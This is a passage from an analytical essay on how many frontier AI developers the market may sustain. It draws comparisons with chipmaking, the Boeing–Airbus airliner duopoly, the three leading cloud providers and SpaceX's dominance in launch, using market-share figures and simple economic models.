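AI developers can copy a leader more easily than chipmakers can. Engineers learn many of a chip process's settings by running a particular factory, and SMIC's long delay shows how hard it is to rebuild that knowledge without the best machines. GlobalFoundries got its 14 nm process sooner because Samsung agreed to license it. Chow argues that AI methods spread without the owner's help when staff change employer. He concludes that only spending separates the developers, but a follower that learns the leader's methods also avoids some of the research costs. His argument that methods spread therefore weakens his comparison with chipmaking.

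Entry is also faster in AI than in chipmaking. A new AI developer can rent computing or buy the same chips as its rivals, which is how xAI caught up so quickly. A new chipmaker can buy the same equipment as TSMC, if governments allow it, but must then develop a process and raise the yield. Even TSMC planned on taking about four years to get a factory in Arizona running a 5 nm process that it already used in Taiwan. Renting also reduces the loss if an AI developer fails, because the data centre's owner can rent the computers to someone else, though the money spent on research and training is still lost.

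AI customers can also switch suppliers more easily than chip designers, who must plan a product around one factory. A programmer can often change models by editing a few lines of code. A newcomer with a better model can therefore win sales quickly, but a developer that falls behind may lose its revenue before it finishes its next model. Intel had time to recover from its delays partly because its factories made Intel's own processors. Google and Meta have similar protection because their other businesses pay for their AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on customers who could leave.

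Memory chips have few major suppliers even though buyers can switch between them easily. The whole industry follows common specifications, so one company's memory can often replace another's. Wong and Plummer credit this with helping Chinese memory makers progress faster than Chinese makers of logic chips. But Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix still had more than 85 per cent of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The cost of large factories kept the number of major producers low.

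Falling behind may be worse for an AI developer than for a chipmaker. A company that stops making leading-edge chips can sell older kinds for many years, because products such as a car's window controls do not need the latest process. An AI developer that stops at last year's quality soon competes with free open-weight models. Because it would have less business left than GlobalFoundries had, it may keep spending at a loss for longer, or fail completely when its investors stop funding it.

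The comparison with chipmaking is strongest on customers' need for a supplier that will keep developing new generations of its product. A company that builds its software around an AI model wants the developer to keep improving it, and may leave early if it expects the developer to drop out. But the comparison gives no reason to think that AI developers' costs will grow faster than their sales for twenty years, as chipmakers' did. If they don't, the narrowing Chow forecasts would need some other cause, such as one developer learning much faster than the rest.

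### AI developers and their chip suppliers

Chipmaking is also part of AI's supply chain, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan and also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the EUV machines, and the newest version costs more than $400 million.

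A single firm sells about 86 per cent of AI chips, according to Akimitsu, but AI developers have not yet become as concentrated as their suppliers. A dominant supplier usually gains from having many customers, because a few large buyers could bargain harder over price.

A shortage can change that. TrendForce reports that customers had fully booked TSMC's 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm production in the second quarter of 2026. In a shortage, suppliers decide who gets chips, and a developer that can pay in advance for a large order has an advantage. A developer left with older chips would struggle to compensate, since CSET's *AI Chips* estimated in 2020 that using older AI chips made advanced AI at least ten times as expensive. A few chip companies could therefore limit the number of AI leaders even if the AI market had room for more.

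AI spending now also helps to pay for new generations of chips. If the trends of the 2010s had continued, the leading edge would have had room for only one manufacturer at some point between 2026 and 2032. Demand has since grown much faster. TechInsights expects foundry sales to rise by 29 per cent in 2026, to $253 billion, after a 22 per cent rise in 2025. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that without AI the leading edge would probably have met a much harder limit. If investors lost confidence in AI, chipmakers and AI developers could lose funding for their next generation at the same time.

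## The view that two firms will remain, as in large airliners

Some forecasters expect frontier AI to end up like the market for large airliners, with two developers making the best models and neither driving the other out. In May 2026, the Indian Express article *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Boeing and Airbus, but noted that Google and Meta were also competing.

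The usual argument is that two leaders can deter a third company from trying to overtake them. Suppose two developers have the best models and a third is considering spending $10 billion to surpass them. If it succeeds, the leaders can cut their prices or release a better model they have held back. The third company would then have few customers and might go bankrupt, so it decides not to spend the money.

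That explains why a third firm stays out, but not why the second survives. One suggestion is that large companies would buy enough from the second developer to avoid depending on a monopolist. Another, from Shaked and Sutton's theory of natural oligopoly, is that the second firm can sell to customers who won't pay for the best.

### Which two AI developers?

By late 2026 some commentators thought the duopoly had formed but disagreed about which firms were in it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had annualised revenue of $81 billion and about $70 billion respectively. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it might have to sell shares at a lower valuation than before. The article's photograph showed the heads of Anthropic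 and Google.

*El duopolio de la IA*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Ovaciones, argues that the leaders' advantage will grow because they attract more customers, data and capital. It puts OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI models at 35.2 per cent and Anthropic's at 30.6 per cent, but it also gives 30.6 per cent as the share of companies that use Anthropic. If the figures are shares of companies, they can't be added to show that two firms hold two-thirds of the market, because a company can use both.

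*The Warring States Period* describes how an apparent duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI became a field of five credible American developers in mid-2026, when SpaceX and Meta released new models. Its author had expected high costs to concentrate profits in OpenAI, Anthropic and a few established companies, and admits he underestimated how much money investors would put into challengers. He still thinks the barriers to entry are high. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could keep trying because their other businesses could pay for it. SpaceX also rented spare computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Alphabet for $920 million a month, and could use the income to pay for its next models.

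### How airliners came down to two makers

In 1960 an airline outside the Soviet bloc could order jets from Boeing, Douglas or Convair in the United States, de Havilland or Vickers in Britain, or Sud Aviation in France. Convair gave up on airliners after selling about a hundred jets. Douglas had plenty of orders but ran short of money while filling them, and in 1967 it merged with McDonnell, which made military aircraft.

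Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas then each developed a three-engined wide-body (an airliner with two aisles) for much the same routes. American and United chose McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, while Eastern, TWA and Delta chose Lockheed's L-1011. These large buyers kept two suppliers in business, but the market was too small for both to prosper. Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, calculated that Lockheed sold the L-1011 for less than it cost to build for almost all of its 14 years in production. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion this way, on top of $2.5 billion in development costs, and never made another airliner.

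McDonnell Douglas kept selling updated versions of old designs until it merged with Boeing in 1997. Its customers did little to save it. American, Delta and Continental had each agreed to buy only from Boeing for twenty years, and the European Commission made Boeing give up that exclusivity before approving the merger. An airline benefits when its suppliers compete, but it would rather other airlines bore the cost of keeping a weak supplier alive. Large AI customers would also be tempted to leave that cost to others.

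Airbus entered the market because governments shared the risk. France and West Germany set it up in 1970, and the partner governments lent it much of the money to develop each new model. Airbus repaid this launch aid through a charge on each aircraft it sold, so if a model sold badly, the governments bore part of the loss. A 1992 agreement with the United States capped such support at a third of development costs. Benkard notes that European governments had backed many failures before Airbus. Even with a good aircraft, Airbus won its first large American order, in 1978, only after letting Eastern Air Lines try four A300s free for six months.

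Bombardier, a Canadian maker of smaller jets, tried to enter the market without a government committed to funding it for as long as necessary. Its CSeries had between 100 and 150 seats and competed with the smallest Boeing and Airbus models. In 2016 Boeing won an order from United by offering steep discounts on its 737. The next year Bombardier handed Airbus control of the CSeries programme for no cash, and Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220. If the deterrence argument is right, a third AI developer would meet a similar outcome.

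### How many aircraft a maker must sell

Benkard gives development costs, in 1994 dollars, of $2.5 billion for the L-1011, $3.6 billion for Boeing's 747 and $4.7 billion for its 777. The forecast for the Airbus A380 was about $10 billion. The number of sales needed to recover these costs depends on how quickly the planes sell. In Benkard's simulations, a small wide-body sold for about $66 million on average and cost about $51 million to build, while keeping the factory open cost another $200 million a year. The results below assume a development cost of $3 billion and ignore interest.

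| Aircraft sold per year | Earned per aircraft after factory costs | Aircraft needed to break even | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $11.6 million | about 260 | 5 |
| 20 | $5.6 million | about 540 | 27 |

Lockheed built 250 L-1011s at an average of about 18 a year. In 2006 Airbus said it would need to sell 420 A380s to break even, and it stopped making them in 2021 after delivering 251. Airbus survived because it had other aircraft to sell.

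### Learning and forgetting

Aircraft workers get faster as they repeat a job. The engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936 that the labour and materials needed for each aircraft fell by about 20 per cent whenever a maker's total output doubled. If A is the cost of the first aircraft, then

cost of the nth aircraft = A × n^(−0.32)

because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. A leader building its 400th aircraft has doubled its output twice since its 100th, so its cost has fallen to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, of what it was. A follower building its 100th aircraft therefore pays 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times, what the leader pays. If each then builds another 300, the ratio falls to about 1.20. A follower can catch up on this curve, provided that someone covers its losses in the meantime.

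Lockheed's records show that a manufacturer can also lose experience. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that the labour needed for an L-1011 fell to 226,000 hours by the 112th aircraft, about a sixth of what the first had taken, and then rose. Output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. When it fell, Lockheed laid off experienced workers, and when it recovered, the company often had to train new ones. Under the industry's union contracts, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

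Benkard therefore replaced total output with a stock of experience, E, which fades with time:

E next month = 0.96 × E this month + aircraft built this month

Only 61 per cent of the experience a maker has at the start of a year remains at the end. Doubling the stock of experience, E, reduces the labour needed per aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent. If a maker builds q aircraft every month, E eventually settles at q/0.04, or 25q, which is about two years' output.

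Current sales therefore matter more than past ones. A maker that keeps building a quarter as many aircraft as its rival will need about 2.4 times as much labour for each, however long it stays in business. But if it can match the rival's sales, most of the rival's head start fades within a few years. A new design also reduces the leader's advantage. Only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience carried over to a shorter version of the L-1011 built on the same production line, and presumably less would carry over to a completely different aircraft.

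These estimates help explain why makers sell at a loss, since each sale adds experience that makes later aircraft cheaper to build. In Benkard's 2004 model, a new small wide-body facing three equal rivals sells at first for 33 to 79 per cent of its production cost, and for less when those rivals are experienced. The L-1011 sold for 48 per cent of its cost in 1972, close to the model's prediction of 49 per cent. Benkard concludes that a profit-maximising company would have done much the same as Lockheed, because it had a reasonable chance of doing well later, even though Lockheed's persistence looks foolish in hindsight. Successful aircraft typically took 10 to 15 years to become profitable, and about 40 per cent of aircraft never recovered their full cost.

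However, Benkard's simulated market held an average of 3.8 firms, out of a maximum of four, so his results don't show that only two makers could survive. Each simulated firm made one aircraft type, but a real company can make several, so mergers can leave two companies in a market with room for four types.

### COMAC and the C919

COMAC, a Chinese state company founded in 2008, is trying to become the third large airliner maker. Its C919, which first carried paying passengers in May 2023, competes with the two best-selling airliners, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. COMAC had delivered only 44 C919s by 26 November 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026). It delivered 15 in 2025, after setting a target of 50 and then 75, and expected to deliver about 15 in 2026, against a target of 28.

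Airbus delivers 15 aircraft in about a week. It delivered 82 in November 2026 and Boeing delivered 43, according to provisional figures in Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Airbus needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870 for the year. Chinese airlines have about 300 C919s on order, so COMAC isn't short of customers at home.

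The C919 seems to work well enough. *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that each C919 averages 3.2 flights a day, against 3.7 for the A320. European test pilots found no major hardware risks, according to sources quoted in Chen (2026), *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*. But European airlines still can't fly it, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency hasn't certified it. The agency said in 2025 that certification could take three to six years.

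COMAC also depends on foreign engines. The C919's engine comes from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, and COMAC needs American government export approval for each engine. Finished airframes are sitting in Shanghai without engines while China tests its own replacement. China also held up delivery of at least twenty completed Airbus jets in early 2026. Analysts cited in Up in the Sky's *Is de Airbus-blokkade uit China voorgoed voorbij?* (2026) saw this as pressure on Europe to certify the C919.

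Even after approval, COMAC would still have to build a support network. *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, by the aviation research firm CAPA, points out that foreign airlines also want reliable supplies of parts and access to maintenance. Replacing foreign components with Chinese ones would make COMAC more independent but could make its aircraft harder to sell to those airlines.

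### Where AI differs from airliners

China's progress in AI is strong evidence against a close comparison with airliners. After eighteen years, COMAC still sells almost entirely to Chinese airlines, whereas companies in the United States already use cheap Chinese models for some of their work. AI developers generally don't need a certificate to sell a model abroad, and their customers don't need spare parts.

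Airliner designs also last much longer than AI models. The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still makes new versions of it. An AI model may be out of date within months, so a developer that falls behind can try again soon, while Lockheed had only one chance. But the developer must pay for each attempt and has much less time to earn the money back.

Airlines have good reasons to stay with one type of aircraft, since adding another means training pilots and mechanics. Boeing promised Southwest, which flies only 737s, a refund of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. Benkard believed that switching costs were small, because airlines traded used aircraft freely and 10 to 20 per cent of the wide-body fleet changed operators each year. But an aircraft can move easily to an airline that already flies the type. AI customers have less reason to choose a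 single supplier. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies now use a variety of models and have found that most tasks don't need the most advanced ones.

Limited production helps to keep two airliner makers in business. Boeing and Airbus together planned to deliver only about 1,500 aircraft in 2026, and an airline that can't wait years for one maker has to consider the other. A shortage of computing can have the same effect in AI, though more briefly, because a developer can rent more chips much faster than Airbus can open a production line. Anthropic had frequent outages in spring 2026 because demand for its coding tool exceeded its computing capacity, which gave customers a reason to try a competitor.

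The deterrence argument also applies only to companies that need to profit from their models. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, called its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta released the weights of another model for free. Patience says that Meta makes no money directly from either model. He also argues that free models limit what other developers can charge, even if few customers use them. Bombardier abandoned the CSeries because it could not afford years of losses, but Meta can pay for its AI models out of its advertising revenue. A price cut by the leaders would therefore threaten Meta less, and it may remain as a third or fourth frontier developer for as long as its owners accept the cost.

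## The view that three or four firms will remain, as in cloud computing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to settle at "three, maybe four" developers. He sees the same number of firms in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers and storage over the internet. He said this in early 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

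Amodei runs one of the firms concerned, and the forecast suits it because investors would like to hear that profits will survive competition and regulators would like to hear that no monopoly is coming. He has also told another interviewer that the concentration of power in AI makes him uncomfortable (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

### Why a fourth or fifth firm would stay out

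Amodei thinks monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others. He attributes the small number of cloud companies to the cost of entry. A newcomer might need $100 billion, and its investors would also have to bet that it could match the existing companies' skills. If it succeeded, the competition would reduce the profit margins that had attracted it. Few investors would take that bet, so the existing companies keep margins that are neither "astronomical" nor zero.

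He also expects AI models to differ more than cloud services do, in style and in the kinds of coding they do well, so a customer who prefers one may not leave for a slightly cheaper rival.

Amodei was thinking of the Cournot model, in which N equal firms each have a price-cost margin of 1/N. If customers spend $100 billion, the model gives these results for three and four firms.

| Firms | Margin | Sales per firm | Earnings per firm before sunk cost | Sunk cost per firm that allows this number |
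|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | $33.3 billion | $11.1 billion | $6.25 billion to $11.1 billion |
| 4 | 25% | $25 billion | $6.25 billion | $4 billion to $6.25 billion |

If the sunk cost of entry is $7 billion, three firms each make a profit of $4.1 billion after paying it, about 12 per cent of sales. A fourth firm would cut each firm's earnings before that cost to $6.25 billion. The fourth firm couldn't recover its $7 billion, so it stays out even though the other three are profitable.

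The prediction that three or four firms will remain depends on how they compete. Developers order computing capacity years ahead, which fits a model where firms choose quantities. But a developer with idle chips has a reason to cut its prices, and if the others follow, even three firms could lose most of their margin. The prediction also requires that every entrant care about profit and that each firm's sunk cost be between 4 and 11 per cent of total customer spending.

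Amodei's illustration has a higher margin than three equal Cournot firms would earn. He imagines a developer that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for serving customers, who pay it $150 billion. Its profit is $50 billion, and its margin before training costs is 67 per cent. At the 33 per cent margin of three equal firms, it would take in $75 billion and lose $25 billion. He stresses that the numbers are illustrative, but a profit like that would require models different enough, or computing scarce enough, to keep prices well above the Cournot level.

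His view of research spending also points to more than four firms. He says developers will limit their training budgets because returns diminish: raising training from 50 to 70 per cent of computing provides only 1.4 times as much computing for training, which improves the model very little. In the Cournot model where firms choose how much to spend on quality, the market supports three or four firms only if doubling quality multiplies the sunk cost by between about 6 and 85. If doubling quality multiplied the sunk cost by 1,000, the market would support six.

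### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that AI already had three leading firms and they were losing money. Amodei replied that each model was profitable even though the companies were not. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving a profit of $2 billion after training costs, but the company is already spending $10 billion on the next model. He expects training budgets to level off, because computing has been growing about threefold a year and the economy cannot grow nearly that fast, and he expects the losses to end when they do.

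Anthropic's accounts since then partly support Amodei. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amodei had told Patel to expect such swings, because a developer that buys computing in advance profits when demand exceeds its forecast and loses money when demand falls short.

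However, his example leaves out some large costs. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That was less than the two-thirds in his example, but sales, marketing and payments to partners took another 20 per cent, and the company made an operating loss over the six months.

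Patel also argued that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. A developer that stopped training new models might make money for two months and then lose its advantage, he said, so the industry would need endless progress to stay profitable. Amodei disagreed, again pointing to the cost of entry.

That reply is not fully convincing, because the cost of entry could fall if progress stopped. A new cloud company would still need data centres, but a new AI developer would have a fixed target that became cheaper to match each year. Developers of free open-weight models would eventually match it too.

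Patel's last objection was that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI methods, and that AI research depends heavily on intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant. Amodei answered that coding was advancing quickly but that some other parts of AI research were not. He had already acknowledged that if AI models could build other AI models, the ability to make them might spread throughout the economy. He thinks this would remove companies' advantages in every industry at once, but that it lies well beyond the point where AI matches "a country of geniuses".

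Anthropic plans to use the same development to stay ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, interprets the company's share prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Outsiders could use AI to enter the market only if they had access to good enough models and enough computing power to run them. If the leaders kept their best models for their own research, the number of leading firms might fall from three or four to one.

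### How cloud came to have three leaders

Amazon launched its storage service S3 and its computer rental service EC2 in 2006, and it has led the market since. Microsoft opened its cloud service, Azure, in 2010, and Google began renting out virtual computers in 2012. All three already ran large data centres for their own products and had profits from other businesses to invest. Some well-funded competitors gave up, including Hewlett-Packard, which closed its public cloud in 2016.

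Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) notes that Amazon's share has fallen from over 32 per cent in 2021. Its two main rivals gained most of what it lost. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three leaders' combined share at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 per cent two years later. Synergy's latest figures, reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), again total 61 per cent.

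| Provider | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 15% | 16% |

Other estimates are higher. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies 67 per cent of the market, but ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста* (2026) reports that this covers only public cloud services. The research firm Omdia estimated 66 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*.

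The leaders' second-quarter shares alone produce almost exactly Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud, so that figure seems to leave out the smaller providers. Adding them to the third-quarter shares gives about 1,350, equivalent to 7.4 firms of equal size. Cloud has three clear leaders but is still well below the American threshold for high concentration, because many small companies share the other 39 per cent of the market.

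Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba each had 4 per cent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). SpaceX had 3 per cent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic had 2 per cent each. Twelve other companies, including IBM, Tencent, Huawei and OpenAI, had about 1 per cent each.

Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out the graphics chips (GPUs) used for AI. CoreWeave, the best known, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. ITPro reported in *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) that nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers by mid-2026. SpaceX reached the top ten in the same year it began selling cloud services.

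These newcomers show that the need for capital does not keep everyone out. They entered when AI created demand for a new kind of computing, so they didn't have to persuade banks and shops to move their existing systems. None is close to the leaders in size, though. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told TelecomTV that many would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

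The number of leaders also depends on where customers are. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) examined the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area together. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of infrastructure services, while Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Those shares give an HHI of at least 1,825, even without the smaller providers. In that region, cloud looks more like a market with two leaders than three or four.

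### Why cloud customers rarely leave

The CMA found that less than 1 per cent of customers switched cloud provider each year. Large customers often use more than one provider but still spend most of their cloud budget with one.

Moving to another cloud is expensive partly because providers charge customers to transfer their data out. These egress fees are especially high for customers with a lot of stored data. Each provider also has its own features and interfaces, so a customer who moves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Microsoft can also charge Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. Programs that need that software may therefore be more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

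The CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft have for years earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital". Amodei's argument can explain why some profit survives in a market that is expensive to enter. But part of the profit in cloud comes from customers who find it hard to leave, so cloud profits are not evidence that high entry costs alone would protect AI developers' margins.

Regulators are trying to make switching easier. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch and to reduce them for those who use several clouds. From January 2027, IBM will stop charging European customers egress fees for switching, under the European Union's Data Act, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work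 of moving software between clouds. Forecasters are using cloud's past to predict the future of AI, but cloud may become more competitive if these changes succeed.

### Switching between AI models

A company usually keeps its data and software outside the AI model it uses, so it has little to move when it switches models. Omdia told Computer Weekly that companies increasingly require support for several models so that they can control costs and keep working if one supplier fails. Amazon's cloud offers Claude and 18 open-weight models, and Google's cloud sells DeepSeek and Kimi models alongside Gemini. A customer can therefore change models without changing cloud provider.

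Anthropic's customers seem fairly free to leave. Many pay for what they use, so they can move part of their work elsewhere without waiting for a subscription to end. Its five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If one of them switched to a better or cheaper model, Anthropic could lose more income than a cloud company would lose if thousands of small customers left.

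Easy switching between AI companies doesn't necessarily lead to more leaders, because it also increases price competition. Amodei's forecast therefore relies more on differences between models than on the customer loyalty that protects cloud companies.

Switching may become harder as AI does more of a company's work. Prompts and checks that suit one model may need changing for another, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) may need permissions and access to a company's files and internal tools. Developers may also sell AI as part of software that offices already use. The CMA decided to investigate Microsoft's business software from May 2026, partly to ensure that competing AI tools can work with it. If customers can't easily connect other developers' models to that software, the AI market could become more like the cloud market.

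### Cloud companies as suppliers and owners

The big cloud companies are also part of the AI industry. Google trains its own frontier models, and Microsoft, a long-standing backer of OpenAI, renewed its partnership with the company in October 2025. After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7 per cent of its capital stock and Google 13.7 per cent (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, 2026). Neither stake carries voting rights. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

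The same companies sell Anthropic much of its computing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses all the capacity. Some of the money that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic therefore returns to them as payment for computing.

The cloud companies also control an important route to customers. Their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of those fees went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three companies kept roughly 35 per cent of what customers paid for Claude through their marketplaces. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and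 could favour their own models.

Such ties could keep an extra developer in business. A cloud company that offers several good models has more to sell and depends less on any one developer, so it may finance one that other investors would abandon. Google also has slightly less reason to undercut Anthropic while it owns part of the company, because it benefits in part from sales that Gemini loses to Claude. But a cloud company could stop supporting its partners if its own models became good enough to replace theirs.

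Because of these ties, a similar number of leaders in AI and cloud computing would be weak evidence that the two markets work the same way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can influence how many AI developers survive by deciding which ones to fund, what to charge them for computing and which models to promote. AI developers are also entering the cloud business, and SpaceX and Anthropic already appear in Synergy's ranking of the largest providers.

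## The view that one firm can pull far ahead, as SpaceX did in space launch

SpaceX carried roughly four-fifths of the mass launched into orbit in 2025. It built its lead by landing and reusing the first stages of its rockets, which made later launches cheaper. Its rivals are still in business but far behind. Some writers on AI think one developer could pull away similarly, by making an advance that lowers the cost of its own further progress.

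The advance they have in mind is an AI system that can do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". *The Warring States Period* applies the idea to today's developers, saying that the first one whose models greatly speed up its own research would attract capital and talent, which would extend its lead. The essay's base case is that this won't happen within the next few years, and that the lead will keep passing from one developer to another until it does.

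### When a lead would grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project pulls far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the change takes days, a project a few months ahead will finish before any rival has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the change took months or years.

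Research must also not become harder faster than the AI researchers improve, a condition that Korinek and Vipra attached to their own warning of monopoly. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition as a number, r. It is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, so

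time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and a follower is six months behind on the same path. At first the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If r is 1.5, the leader completes ten doublings in about four years and four months, and its software is then more than eight times as efficient, even though the follower is still only six months behind. If r is 0.75, the same lag leaves the leader's software only 1.2 times as efficient by the third doubling. A forecaster who counts leaders by months of lag might therefore include a follower whose software customers consider far inferior.

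The example assumes that the follower has no more computing power than the leader and learns nothing from the leader's work. In space launch, rivals took about ten years to repeat the leader's advance, even though they could watch it on video.

### From two superpowers to one dominant company

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. France reached orbit in 1965 and Japan in February 1970. China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970, although other countries had tightly restricted its access to important technology, according to Global Times' *China's Long March rockets carry forward historic grit for new space exploration* (2026). Britain launched a satellite on its own rocket only once, in October 1971, three months after cancelling the programme. Several European countries jointly developed the Ariane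 rocket, which first flew in 1979, and India reached orbit in 1980.

A fairly large number of countries still launch rockets. Japan, India and South Korea each launched one in October 2026, according to *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026). Russia, Europe, the United States and China launched in November, according to *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026).

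The number of American suppliers fell over the same decades. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had each developed a large rocket in the 1990s, expecting many more commercial satellites than customers ever ordered. In 2006 they combined these businesses as United Launch Alliance (ULA), which left the United States with one main supplier. The Department of Defense supported the merger because ULA would keep both rockets flying, giving the military a backup if one design failed. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the cost of a ULA mission at over $400 million and blames ULA's reliance on more than 1,200 subcontractors.

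Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its small Falcon 1 rocket failed three times before reaching orbit in September 2008, and the much larger Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. In December 2015, after a launch to orbit, SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster, the large first stage that lifts the rocket off the ground. In March 2017 it launched a used booster for the first time.

### How large SpaceX's lead is

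Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026) reports 325 orbital launches and 4,544 spacecraft in 2025. American companies made 193 of the launches, Chinese organisations 93 and Russia 17, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. The American lead was larger by mass. The United States launched 2,921 tons, China 338 and Russia 67, according to an analysis by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell cited in Aviation Week.

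Counts of orbital launch attempts in 2025 vary slightly. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* gives 329, of which SpaceX made 170. The trade publication SpaceNews counted 324 because it left out five tests of SpaceX's Starship rocket that were not meant to reach orbit, according to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026).

SpaceX's share varies much more with the choice of measure. The two estimates by mass below both use SpaceX's own figure of 2,213 tonnes.

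| Measure, 2025 | SpaceX's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Number of spacecraft | 85% |
| Mass, using BryceTech's world total | 82% |
| Mass, using McDowell's world total | 69% |
| Launch attempts | 52% |
| Launches other than those for Starlink | about 20% |

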